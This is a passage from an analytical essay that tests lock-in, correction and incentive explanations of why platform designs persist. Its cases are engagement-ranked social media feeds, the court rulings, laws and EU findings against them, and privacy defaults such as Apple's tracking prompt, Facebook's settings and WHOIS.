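The core of the incentive view is that a company with a mature product decides again every year, if only by doing nothing, whether to keep each feature. Suppose a new platform can order its posts in a way that earns 100 a year or in a way that users would prefer, which earns 90. Changing from the first design to the second costs 5, once. The platform keeps the first design. Fifteen years later these amounts are a hundred times larger, so the designs earn 10,000 and 9,000 a year and the change costs 500. The platform still keeps the first design, and the cost of changing doesn't affect the decision, because the company would refuse even if the change were free.

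Before they had a business, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The prediction appeared in their 1998 paper on the search engine, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They chose to start Google without advertising, but in 2000 the company replaced that choice with one that made money and began to sell advertisements beside its results. On the lock-in view, the early choice should have survived.

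The competition scholar Dina Srinivasan similarly argues, in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), that Facebook first attracted users by promising more privacy than its rivals, and could track them across the web for advertising only after those rivals had gone. The writer Cory Doctorow calls the general pattern "enshittification". In his account, a platform treats its users well until they cannot easily leave, then exploits them for the benefit of business customers, and finally exploits the business customers too. He argues that competition, regulation, outsiders who can build compatible services and staff who object all restrain this process, and that platforms decay when these restraints weaken. Sanders and Schneier see the same sequence in social media as a whole, which promised individuals power and influence twenty years ago and ended up controlling them.

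In all these accounts, the company introduces the harmful design late, once it has enough control to impose it. Anyone who scrutinized the original product early on would have found little to object to. The remedy is to change what the owner gains from the design, through competition, a ban on the profitable practice or a penalty large enough to matter, and a government can do this whether the platform is new or long established.

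Timing still matters in the same worked example, however. If a regulator has a 25% chance of catching the platform each year, the penalty has to exceed 40 in the first year to make the better design more profitable, and 4,000 fifteen years later. The platform would also spend up to 10 a year on lawyers and lobbyists to defend its design at the start, and up to 1,000 later. If the regulator's budget and political support have not grown at the same rate, a late rule will be harder to pass and enforce, even though the company could still rewrite its software in weeks. This is the political half of what Harris and Raskin called entanglement, and it does not require technical lock-in.

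Profits can also be path dependent, so an incentive that looks like a fixed fact about the market can be the result of an early choice. The 10,000 that the platform earns from its first design partly reflects fifteen years of building a sales force, measurement tools and relationships with advertisers around that design. If the platform had spent those years developing the other design, the gap in profit might be smaller or might have closed.

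The incentive view also risks becoming an explanation that fits every case. Any design that persists must in some sense suit somebody, so "it lasted because it paid" can be said of every design that lasted. The claim is informative only with independent evidence, such as an internal test in which a company measured what it would lose by switching to the alternative, or a change of design soon after the payoff changed.

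### Where the three views part

All three views can explain why a design lasts, but they differ on what would have happened under other conditions. Five questions distinguish the views.

| Question | Lock-in view | Correction view | Incentive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does being early matter once incentives are held fixed? | Yes, before users and businesses have invested | Rarely, because nobody yet knows what to prevent | Little, because the owner will return to whatever pays |
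| Can one owner change course quickly? | Only at a cost that grows with the product | Yes, and it will when the fault is clear | Yes, but only if it gains |
| Can outsiders force change late? | With great difficulty, because dependants resist | Yes, through courts and general law | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the profit |
| What happens where no one owns the system? | The early design freezes | Engineers and users improve it piece by piece | It stands still, because no one earns enough by changing it |
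| Was a better choice known at the start? | Often, or early scrutiny could have found it | No, it is visible only in hindsight | Often, but it would have earned less |

The first question is the hardest to answer from history, because an early rule usually changes incentives as well as timing. The most useful cases are those in which a regulator or the company changed the design while the company's source of revenue stayed the same.

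Evidence about the speed of change is easier to find, but it has to separate legal delay from the time needed to make the change. A company may spend five years fighting an order in court and five weeks carrying it out. Only the five weeks measure how hard the design is to change. The five years reflect how much the design is worth to the company and how well it can use the legal system, yet supporters of early rules sometimes count the whole period as lock-in.

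The lock-in and incentive views both predict that a system with no owner will stay as it is, so a lack of change can't show which view is right. They differ on what would start a change. On the incentive view, each network operator gains too little from moving, so a payment to each should be enough. On the lock-in view, moving is useless until most others have moved, so small payments will achieve nothing, as in Arthur's example of a modest reward for driving on the left, and somebody has to set a date for everyone to move.

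A warning counts as early knowledge of a design fault only if someone gave it while the product was small and named both the fault and a workable alternative. Page and Brin's prediction about advertising comes close. They named the fault and argued for a transparent search engine in the academic world, but they did not explain who would pay for one at the scale Google reached.

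## Engagement feeds: one owner, and a design that keeps paying

Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, among the largest American social networks, all showed the newest posts first when they were small. They switched to engagement-ranked feeds, which order posts by predicted clicks, comments or viewing time, after they had grown to hundreds of millions of users. People who call social media a case of lock-in usually have the ranked feed in mind, and they often describe it as an original design that nobody could change afterwards, but on these networks it replaced an earlier one.

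### From newest first to ranked

At first Facebook had no feed, and users looked up their friends' pages one by one. In September 2006, when the site had around ten million users, it launched the News Feed, which collected friends' updates on the home page. Hundreds of thousands of people joined a protest group within days, because the feed announced changes in their profiles and relationships to all their friends. Mark Zuckerberg apologised, his engineers added privacy controls, and the feed stayed. The protesters gave an early warning about exposure, but few objected to the order of the posts, which was once simply chronological, according to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin.

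Facebook began sorting its feed by popularity by default in 2009, when it had more than 300 million users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) dates Twitter's first feed algorithm to 2016, and Instagram dropped chronological order that year. TikTok better fits the idea that early design choices get locked in, since its "For You" feed of recommended videos was central to the app from the beginning.

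The owners kept changing their feeds but rarely gave up much ranking. Instagram users complained for two years about the loss of time order. The company responded in March 2018 by making newer posts more likely to appear near the top, but it did not restore the old feed (Fortune, 2018). That month Facebook also ended a trial in countries including Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala and Serbia. *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* (Vanian, 2018) reports that the trial had split the feed in two, with friends and family in one half and companies, celebrities and media outlets in the other, and that Facebook dropped the idea after feedback from users. In March 2022 Instagram brought back a time-ordered feed, but only as an option that users had to select each time.

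Four months later Zuckerberg said that posts recommended from outside a user's own network made up 15% of Facebook and Instagram feeds, and that Meta planned to double the share by the end of 2023. Fortune (2022) also quoted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitting that people were frustrated with a new full-screen design and that "the usage data isn't great". Instagram ended its test of the design within weeks because of the poor usage figures, whereas two years of complaints about time order had led to a small adjustment.

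A supporter of the lock-in view could reply that the binding choice came earlier, when these companies chose to rely on advertising revenue, and that ranking followed from it. This argument is better than the usual one, but it concerns a business model. It also implies that a 2006 rule about feed design would have protected the time-ordered feed only while someone enforced it against the owner's interest.

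### How a ranking score works

A ranked feed begins with the posts a user could see. Software estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each one. It multiplies each probability by a point value the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and puts the post with the highest total first.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports the points that Facebook adopted in 2018, which The Wall Street Journal obtained. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the total according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The table leaves out that adjustment and applies the points to three invented posts with invented probabilities.

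| Post | Chance of a like (1 point) | Chance of a reaction (5 points) | Chance of a significant comment (30 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Divisive political article | 5% | 8% | 4% | 0.05 + 0.40 + 1.20 = 1.65 |
| Local news report | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.35 |

The political article ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If every action earned one point, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.25 to the article's 0.17. An engineer can therefore reverse the order by editing two numbers, without users having to learn anything new or outside companies having to agree.

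### The change of target in 2018

Facebook introduced the new points in January 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, because people would spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz found another motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The change worked for the business. Time on the site did fall, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

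Many businesses had organised themselves around the old formula, the kind of dependence that Harris and Raskin call entanglement, but this did not protect them when Facebook changed it. In the first half of 2018 BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% compared with the previous six months, Breitbart's by 46%, and that of the local news site Topix by 53%. Dependants do resist changes, and senior Republicans complained to Facebook in June, but the company could ignore them and keep the new formula. The people who depended on the feed adapted to it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative.

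Facebook's own data scientists also wanted to alter the formula, because it rewarded outrage. One part of it boosted posts that users were likely to reshare down long chains. Facebook removed this boost for posts about politics and health in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing the idea, but according to an internal memo he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of the interactions the formula was built to increase.

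This is good evidence for the incentive view. The company knew about the fault, had already used a remedy on some topics, and weighed that remedy against engagement. In August 2021, under public criticism over the election protests that led to the attack on the US Capitol, it began to reduce the weight of comments and shares for political posts more widely.

### Experiments with the ranking turned off

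Facebook had already tested removing ranking in February 2018, when a researcher there turned it almost completely off for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. Kantrowitz (2021), *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, first reported the test, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main results. Engagement dropped sharply. Users hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow. They also scrolled for longer in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and Facebook earned more from them.

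That last result fits poorly with a simple version of the incentive view, since the company kept a design that earned less in its own test. Managers probably expected annoyed users to gradually leave, and Facebook regularly warned investors that falling engagement could seriously harm its revenue. Habit may also have played a part. In a May 2018 presentation quoted by Cameron and colleagues, an employee wrote that the value of ranking was "often taken as an article of faith" and that questioning it felt "slightly blasphemous".

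The largest published experiment took place during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and 16 other academics worked with Meta researchers on several studies, including one that compared ranked and time-ordered feeds. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. From October to December, some saw the newest posts first while a control group kept the normal feed.

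People with the time-ordered feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that some of that time went to rivals, with TikTok use up 36% and YouTube use up 20%. On Facebook, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Measures of political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

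Chronological feeds were therefore not plainly better for users, at least on the measures the researchers chose. They were clearly worse for Meta, which lost attention to competitors. A company that switched back alone would lose attention too. A rule covering every platform would prevent much of that loss, because users would have fewer ranked feeds to move to.

Three months may be too short to change people's politics. Participants also saw posts written by people whose own feeds were still ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking can affect attitudes indirectly by changing what people choose to write, and that an experiment on individual readers cannot detect this. The Polish party's move to negative posts is an example of ranking changing what people write.

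Gauthier and colleagues ran a different kind of test on X (formerly Twitter), without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the time-ordered feed for seven weeks, assigning them at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the time-ordered one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

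Among people used to time order, the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, both modest effects. These users were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people used to the ranked feed, turning it off made no significant difference to any of these measures, even though this group was three times as large, which should have made a real effect easier to detect.

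Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. This is path dependence at the level of the individual, because a user's current feed depends on what the software recommended earlier.

The Facebook presentation describes a similar effect. Its author argued that ranking removes almost all the downside of a weak friendship, since users with nothing in common rarely see each other's posts. People therefore accept friends and pages freely, and when ranking is turned off, all of those posts appear at once. Tests that turn off ranking on a mature platform compare it with a time-ordered feed drawn from these cluttered lists, which probably makes time order look worse than it would have if the platform had never given it up. Of all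 the evidence on feeds, this comes closest to real lock-in, although users can undo it by pruning their lists.

Showing posts in time order does not always lose the owner much engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if every user had a time-ordered feed. On average, each user would make 1.5 fewer retweets, but engagement would rise in about a third of the months.

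Platforms can also change a ranked feed without switching to time order. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports experiments on X that kept the ranked feed but moved hostile partisan posts up or down. Showing fewer of these posts made users less angry and sad while they scrolled, and had no measurable effect on how often they visited. Users averaged 1.49 daily sessions with the change and 1.53 without it. The 2.6% difference could easily be chance, but a company that sells attention would want to rule out a real loss before making the change.

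### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

The owner can change the feed, but its users may not be free to leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this in experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram, with real money depending on their answers. The usual way to value a free service is to ask how much someone would want to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, the students gained from both platforms.

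The measure ignores a platform's effect on people who don't use it. A student who leaves Instagram alone misses the conversation, so part of the payment they demand is compensation for exclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a student would want $50 to quit alone but would pay $20 for everyone, including them, to quit together. The $50 makes the platform look valuable, even though the student would be better off without it. When Bursztyn and colleagues accounted for this effect, their estimate of the students' total benefit became negative, and they found active users who would prefer the platforms not to exist.

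This is a coordination failure of the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, and no single user can gain by fixing it. But the students valued whole platforms, so the results do not show whether they would have been happy with Instagram if it put the newest posts first. Students are also more likely than most adults to have a social life that runs through one app.

### A Dutch court tests how long a change takes

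The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that is not based on profiling the user. Meta offered one, but made it hard to find and switched people back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, asked Meta to respect users' choices and sued when it refused.

On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta was using a "dark pattern", a design that wears down people's resistance, by making them choose the non-profiled feed again each time (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users and the non-profiled feed easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it failed to comply.

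Meta answered that complying with the order would require radical changes to its platforms and take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should lapse after the Dutch elections at the end of that month. Fabbri notes in *Ineffective by design* that the two arguments together amounted to making no change. An appeal court then suspended enforcement until the end of December, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling.

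Meta's estimate was too long, but not absurdly so. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) accepted that two weeks had been unrealistic. Meta withheld the new version from about 4% of users until mid-March while it fixed bugs, so the full job took about five and a half months. All of these periods are short compared with the years that the large platforms have run ranked feeds.

On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order. By then Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it would contest that finding in a full trial. The court judged the original penalty too weak and doubled the maximum to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta has since asked the Dutch Supreme Court to review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If it wins, Dutch users may go back to the version that Meta offers in the rest of the EU.

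Even the higher maximum is little more than Facebook's average hourly revenue in 2020, when it took in $86 billion. Meta complied anyway, which suggests that compliance cost it little. The profiled feed is still the default for everyone, and the order helps only people who look for an alternative. By the definitions used for these histories, this is a partial reversal for two reasons, because it covers one country and only gives users an option.

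How much the option matters depends on how many people use it, and the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, is still trying to find out. According to Fabbri, the Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research that would include how often users switch to a non-profiled feed. The best available clue is that 24% of Gauthier's participants were already using X's time-ordered feed. They were fairly active American users, and the time-ordered feed was a tab at the top of their screen. If Dutch users behaved the same way, about three-quarters would still have the profiled feed. People tend to keep default privacy settings too.

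### Laws on feeds for minors

American states have gone further than the Dutch court by changing the default, but only for young people. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 a personalised feed without a parent's verified consent. With consent, the feed is limited by default to one hour a day. New York passed a similar law that year, the SAFE for Kids Act, and left the detailed rules to its attorney general.

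TikTok, Meta and Google sued California in November 2025. TikTok argues that the feed is its own editorial speech, which the First Amendment protects from government control (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*). The companies relied on a 2024 US Supreme Court ruling that treated a platform's content moderation as protected expression.

On 5 August 2026 the federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Davila agreed that banning posts about self-harm expresses a value, but held that predicting what will keep someone scrolling does not express one. A platform recommends cat videos because its software expects the user to watch them, not because its directors value them. Davila called a personalised feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their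 own perceived interests".

The history of feeds partly supports both the platforms and the state. Facebook's decision in 2018 to value a comment at 30 times a like was partly a judgement about what kind of social life is worth having, and the company described it that way at the time, which helps the platforms. The memos about falling engagement support the state's case. Comparing a feed to a mirror is doubtful, because the X experiment found that a ranked feed changed some users' political opinions. The legal distinction could survive that finding, since software can influence people without its owner meaning to express anything.

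The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a separate objection on behalf of users. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, argues that teenagers have their own right to receive other people's speech, and that the law makes them get a parent's permission before software may recommend it. Davila's answer does not address this, because it concerns only whether the companies are speaking. A better reply is that teenagers can still follow and search for whatever they like, so the law affects how posts reach them more than which posts they may read. This is still a real burden for teenagers on a platform as large as TikTok, where recommendations are the main way to find anything, but it is lighter than a ban.

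Later in August, Davila refused a second request to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies have appealed to the federal Ninth Circuit court, where the state filed its defence in October. In that filing, the state called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The appeal is pending, and the law remains in force.

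California has passed a stricter law. AB 1709, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, bans personalised feeds and automatically playing videos for users under 16 from 1 January 2027. The incentive view calls for penalties like the law's fines of up to $50,000 for each child affected, under which a platform that gave such a feed to 10,000 children could be fined $500 million. Meta sued on 4 November to protect Facebook, Instagram and Threads, citing the First Amendment and a 1996 federal law that limits platforms' liability for what other people post. Meta says its own limits for teenagers work better, though many of them come from a settlement it reached with California in August (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*). TikTok has also challenged the law in court.

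These cases are mostly about what a legislature may order, and technical difficulty matters little. Platforms can already run different feeds for different ages and countries. The hardest practical problem is working out who is under 16, and that would have been no easier in 2006.

### The European findings on addictive design

The European Commission may go beyond both the Dutch order and the state laws, because its cases concern adults as well as children. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos and can put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time limits insufficient.

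In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) names infinite scroll and autoplay as targets, and Fabbri also quotes the Commission's criticism of "highly personalised recommendations". The Commission issued a second preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them.

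None of these findings is final. The companies can reply and offer changes, and earlier cases have taken a year or more. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" and promised to fight it by every available means. The fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion, roughly a thousand times the cap in the Dutch case. No government has yet made an established platform give up a profitable default for a whole continent, and a final decision on that scale would test whether one can.

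## Default privacy settings: sticky for users, movable by owners

When people call a default sticky, they may mean that users rarely switch away from it or that nobody can change the default itself. Experiments and market data support the first claim, with some large exceptions. The second is usually false, because a company can change the default for everyone who hasn't chosen a setting by editing a value in its software. Users' inertia gives the company more power, since a change to the default affects more people when fewer have adjusted the setting.

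### How firmly a default holds users

In a small but influential early experiment on online consent, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002, *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*) asked 277 members of an online panel whether researchers could contact them about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box marked "Notify me" to agree, 48.2% did, but 96.3% counted as agreeing when they had to tick "Do NOT notify me" to refuse.

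That comparison changes the wording as well as the default. A second experiment, with 235 people, separated the two by asking a yes-or-no question with either one answer or neither selected in advance. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated this experiment with 1,920 Americans recruited on a marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Wording | Answer selected in advance | Agreed, 2002 | Agreed, 2023 |
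|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | agree | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Notify me" | none | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| "Notify me" | refuse | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | agree | 76.9% | 27.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | none | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | refuse | 44.2% | 33.6% |

In 2002, preselecting the refusal lowered agreement by about 30 percentage points under either wording. In 2023, it lowered agreement by 4.5 points under the plain wording and raised it slightly under the negative one. Chandrashekar and colleagues suspect that the original sample, with about 39 people per version, exaggerated the effect. The new participants also did surveys for money, so nearly all of them wanted to hear about more surveys. Many of those who saw the negative wording probably clicked "Yes" without noticing the "NOT".

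The default did influence the same 2023 participants on a question where people are less sure what they want. Asked to imagine registering in a new state, 73.5% agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default, compared with 62.5% when it was not. The original study found 82% and 42%.

People who have no strong preference, or who never notice the question, are therefore much more likely to keep a default than people who know what they want. Most people are in the first group when it comes to privacy settings. Everyone who takes a survey sees the question, whereas a social network can leave it three menus deep, so the laboratory figures probably understate how many people keep a setting they have never seen.

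### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple gave researchers a much larger test by changing a default on the iPhone. Each iPhone has an identifier that lets advertisers recognise it from one app to the next. Apps could previously read the identifier unless the owner turned off access in the phone's settings. After the change, each app had to ask permission in a standard box, and an app that never asked could not read the identifier. Apple could impose this on every developer because it controls the phone's software and its app store.

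*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) covers billions of ads in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of iPhone and iPad ad traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. Koschella runs an advertising technology company, but the size of the fall isn't in much doubt.

Industry figures for the share of people who say yes look higher. PhoneArena's *New report says increasing number of iOS users seeing the value* gives an estimate by the analytics firm Adjust of 16% in May 2021, rising later to 25%, and as much as 75% for some games. By 2025, according to IT Brief UK, the measurement firm AppsFlyer put the rate at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. These firms sell services to advertisers and may not all count the same people. The figures can still be consistent with a low share of trackable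 traffic, because several conditions have to hold at once. Suppose 80% of users have not told their phone to block all such requests, apps ask 60% of those, and 40% of the people asked agree. Then:

- trackable share = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 19%

The rise over time also shows that a company can loosen a default it dislikes. App makers can choose when to ask, and Kraft and colleagues mention waiting until a player has just reached a new level. Willis, in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, examines the assumption that any default will stick for consumers with weak or conflicted preferences, and notes that most consumers oppose tracking yet want many of its benefits. Such people can be persuaded. A default that suits the company tends to last longer than one that doesn't, because the company has no reason to persuade users to change it.

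Wording also affects how many people agree. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either the prompt that Apple requires other companies to use, which asks whether an app may "track" them, or the gentler one that Apple used for personalised ads in its own apps. The "track" prompt lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points.

What did the change cost the businesses that had relied on tracking? Kraft and colleagues found that an ad shown to a trackable user sold for 51% more. If an untrackable ad sells for 1.00 and a trackable one for 1.51, the average price in the United States was:

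- before: 0.73 × 1.51 + 0.27 × 1.00 = 1.37
- after: 0.18 × 1.51 + 0.82 × 1.00 = 1.09

That is a fall of about 20%, close to the 21% revenue loss they report for app publishers. Shops were hurt too. The University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* reports that ad campaigns on Meta's platforms aimed at producing purchases got 36.6% fewer clicks. Facebook bought full-page newspaper ads opposing the change before it took effect, and its parent company later estimated its lost revenue at around $10 billion in 2022.

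Apple went ahead anyway, and the app business adapted. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's store with Google's over an eighteen-month window around the change. The number of new apps on Apple's store dropped sharply but recovered within weeks. Some developers moved from advertising towards payments, but the shift was small, and few apps left. The comparison covers the number and quality of apps but not developers' earnings, so developers may still have lost revenue.

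Tracking did not stop altogether. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 apps from the British store. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary of the results, the share that could read the identifier fell from 50.8% to 24.7%, but many could still collect enough details about a device to recognise it by their combination. Apple's rules forbid this method, which is called fingerprinting.

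Apple's motives were mixed, since it also sells advertising and used a gentler consent prompt for itself. France fined the company €150 million in 2025. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that holding others to stricter criteria than itself may be illegal self-preferencing. In August 2026 it closed the case by making Apple's promises binding. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple will remove the word "tracking" and the warning hand symbol from the prompt, and publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, and that the promises last seven years. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage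 nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*, adds that the new prompt will also appear in other European countries.

So a regulator, too, can change a default question on an established product. This change came five years after the question was introduced and will probably lead to more tracking. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, Dachwitz (2026) expects users to face longer and more complicated requests. Apple still maintains that its original rules were lawful.

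### Facebook's moving default

Facebook moved its defaults in both directions over a longer period. A timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes the site's privacy policies from 2005 to 2010. At first, only people in groups a member had chosen could see the member's personal information. In 2006 the default limited a profile to the member's school or local area. By November 2009 the default for some information was "everyone", meaning the whole internet. A month later Facebook declared some items public, including a member's list of friends, with no setting to hide them. Free Speech Debate's *A short history of disappearing privacy on Facebook* adds that by April 2010 anybody online could see the photos and wall posts of a member who had not changed the settings.

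Facebook's early default was more private, and the company abandoned it when it had about 350 million users. A law fixing the 2005 default in place would have helped protect privacy, but nobody was asking for one because the default seemed fine.

Some users changed their default settings. Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012), in *Silent Listeners*, followed 5,076 early members at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly undergraduates, and recorded each year what a stranger on the same university network could see. Profiles were open to that network by default. The table gives the percentage of members showing each item.

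| Item | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 86 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| High school | 86 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Home town | 79 | 14 | 33 | 41 |
| Favourite music | 67 | 14 | 37 | 36 |
| Phone number | 34 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Over four years, most of these people overrode the default or removed the information. That is a serious exception to the rule that users leave settings alone, though students at a university known for computer science may be unusually able to find them. Then the share showing some kinds of information rose again. Between the 2009 and 2010 snapshots, Facebook introduced its new privacy settings and turned entries such as favourite music into links to public pages. Stutzman and colleagues attribute the reversal to these changes. The pattern supports their explanation. The share showing a home town more than doubled while the share showing a date of birth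 kept falling, and a general loss of interest in privacy would have raised both.

In November 2011, about two years after the change, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving its users, among other things by making information public that they had designated as private. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to have outside auditors check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years (FTC, 2011). In 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the settlement order.

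The settlement did not specify a default for new members. Facebook changed the default on its own in May 2014, when *Making It Easier to Share With Who You Want* (2014) announced that a new member's first post would go to friends unless the member chose otherwise. The default for most people had previously been public. The company said that accidentally sharing with everyone is much worse than accidentally sharing only with friends, but that had been just as true in 2009. The new reason was commercial. IAPP's *To Compete On Privacy, Facebook Will Provide 1.28 Billion Users with Checkup*, citing The New York Times, reports that the company feared people would share less or move to networks friendlier to anonymity.

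Facebook made this change when it had 1.28 billion users, which is strong evidence against the idea that a platform's size locks in its defaults. But the reversal was partial, because existing members kept their settings and got a tool for reviewing them. Much later, Mohanlal's *Investigation*, a study for Bits of Freedom, found that information people add to a Facebook profile is still set to "public" unless they notice a small grey control.

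### Teenagers' accounts, domain records and encrypted messages

Instagram accounts were public by default from the app's launch in 2010. In 2021 the company made new accounts private by default for users under 16, so that only followers they approved could see their posts. In September 2024 it extended this default to the existing accounts of users under 16 and to new accounts opened by 16- and 17-year-olds. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. This is weak evidence of inertia, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

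Instagram had well over a billion users by then, and it moved tens of millions of them within months. The timing again suggests that Meta was responding to legal and political pressure. Dozens of American states had sued the company over harm to children the previous autumn, and it announced the change the day before a US House committee was due to debate a children's online safety bill. The limits on recommended content for minors followed similar pressure.

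A default that many companies share should be harder to change. The WHOIS directory used to list the name, postal address, email and phone number of anyone who registered a domain name, such as a shop's web address. It dates from the early 1980s, when the network's few users mostly knew one another. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, required every company selling names to publish the data. European privacy regulators warned in 2003 that this conflicted with data protection law, and ICANN's members argued about it for 15 years without agreeing on a replacement. Trademark owners and police wanted the records to stay open, and some of the companies selling names also charged extra to hide them.

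The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Eight days earlier, ICANN had adopted emergency rules that let companies that register domain names withhold most of their customers' personal details from the public directory. Many applied the rules to customers everywhere because that was easier than working out whom European law protected. A 2021 study by the consultancy Interisle found that the share of generic domain names whose owners could not be identified from the directory had risen from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. The new default gives owners more privacy but makes it harder for investigators to trace fraudulent websites.

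The WHOIS default, which dated from the internet's early days, seemed locked in for 15 years, but then thousands of companies changed it within a few weeks because they were bound by the same contracts and risked the same fine. Without a body like ICANN to change the contracts, each company would have had to choose between breaking European law and breaking its agreement.

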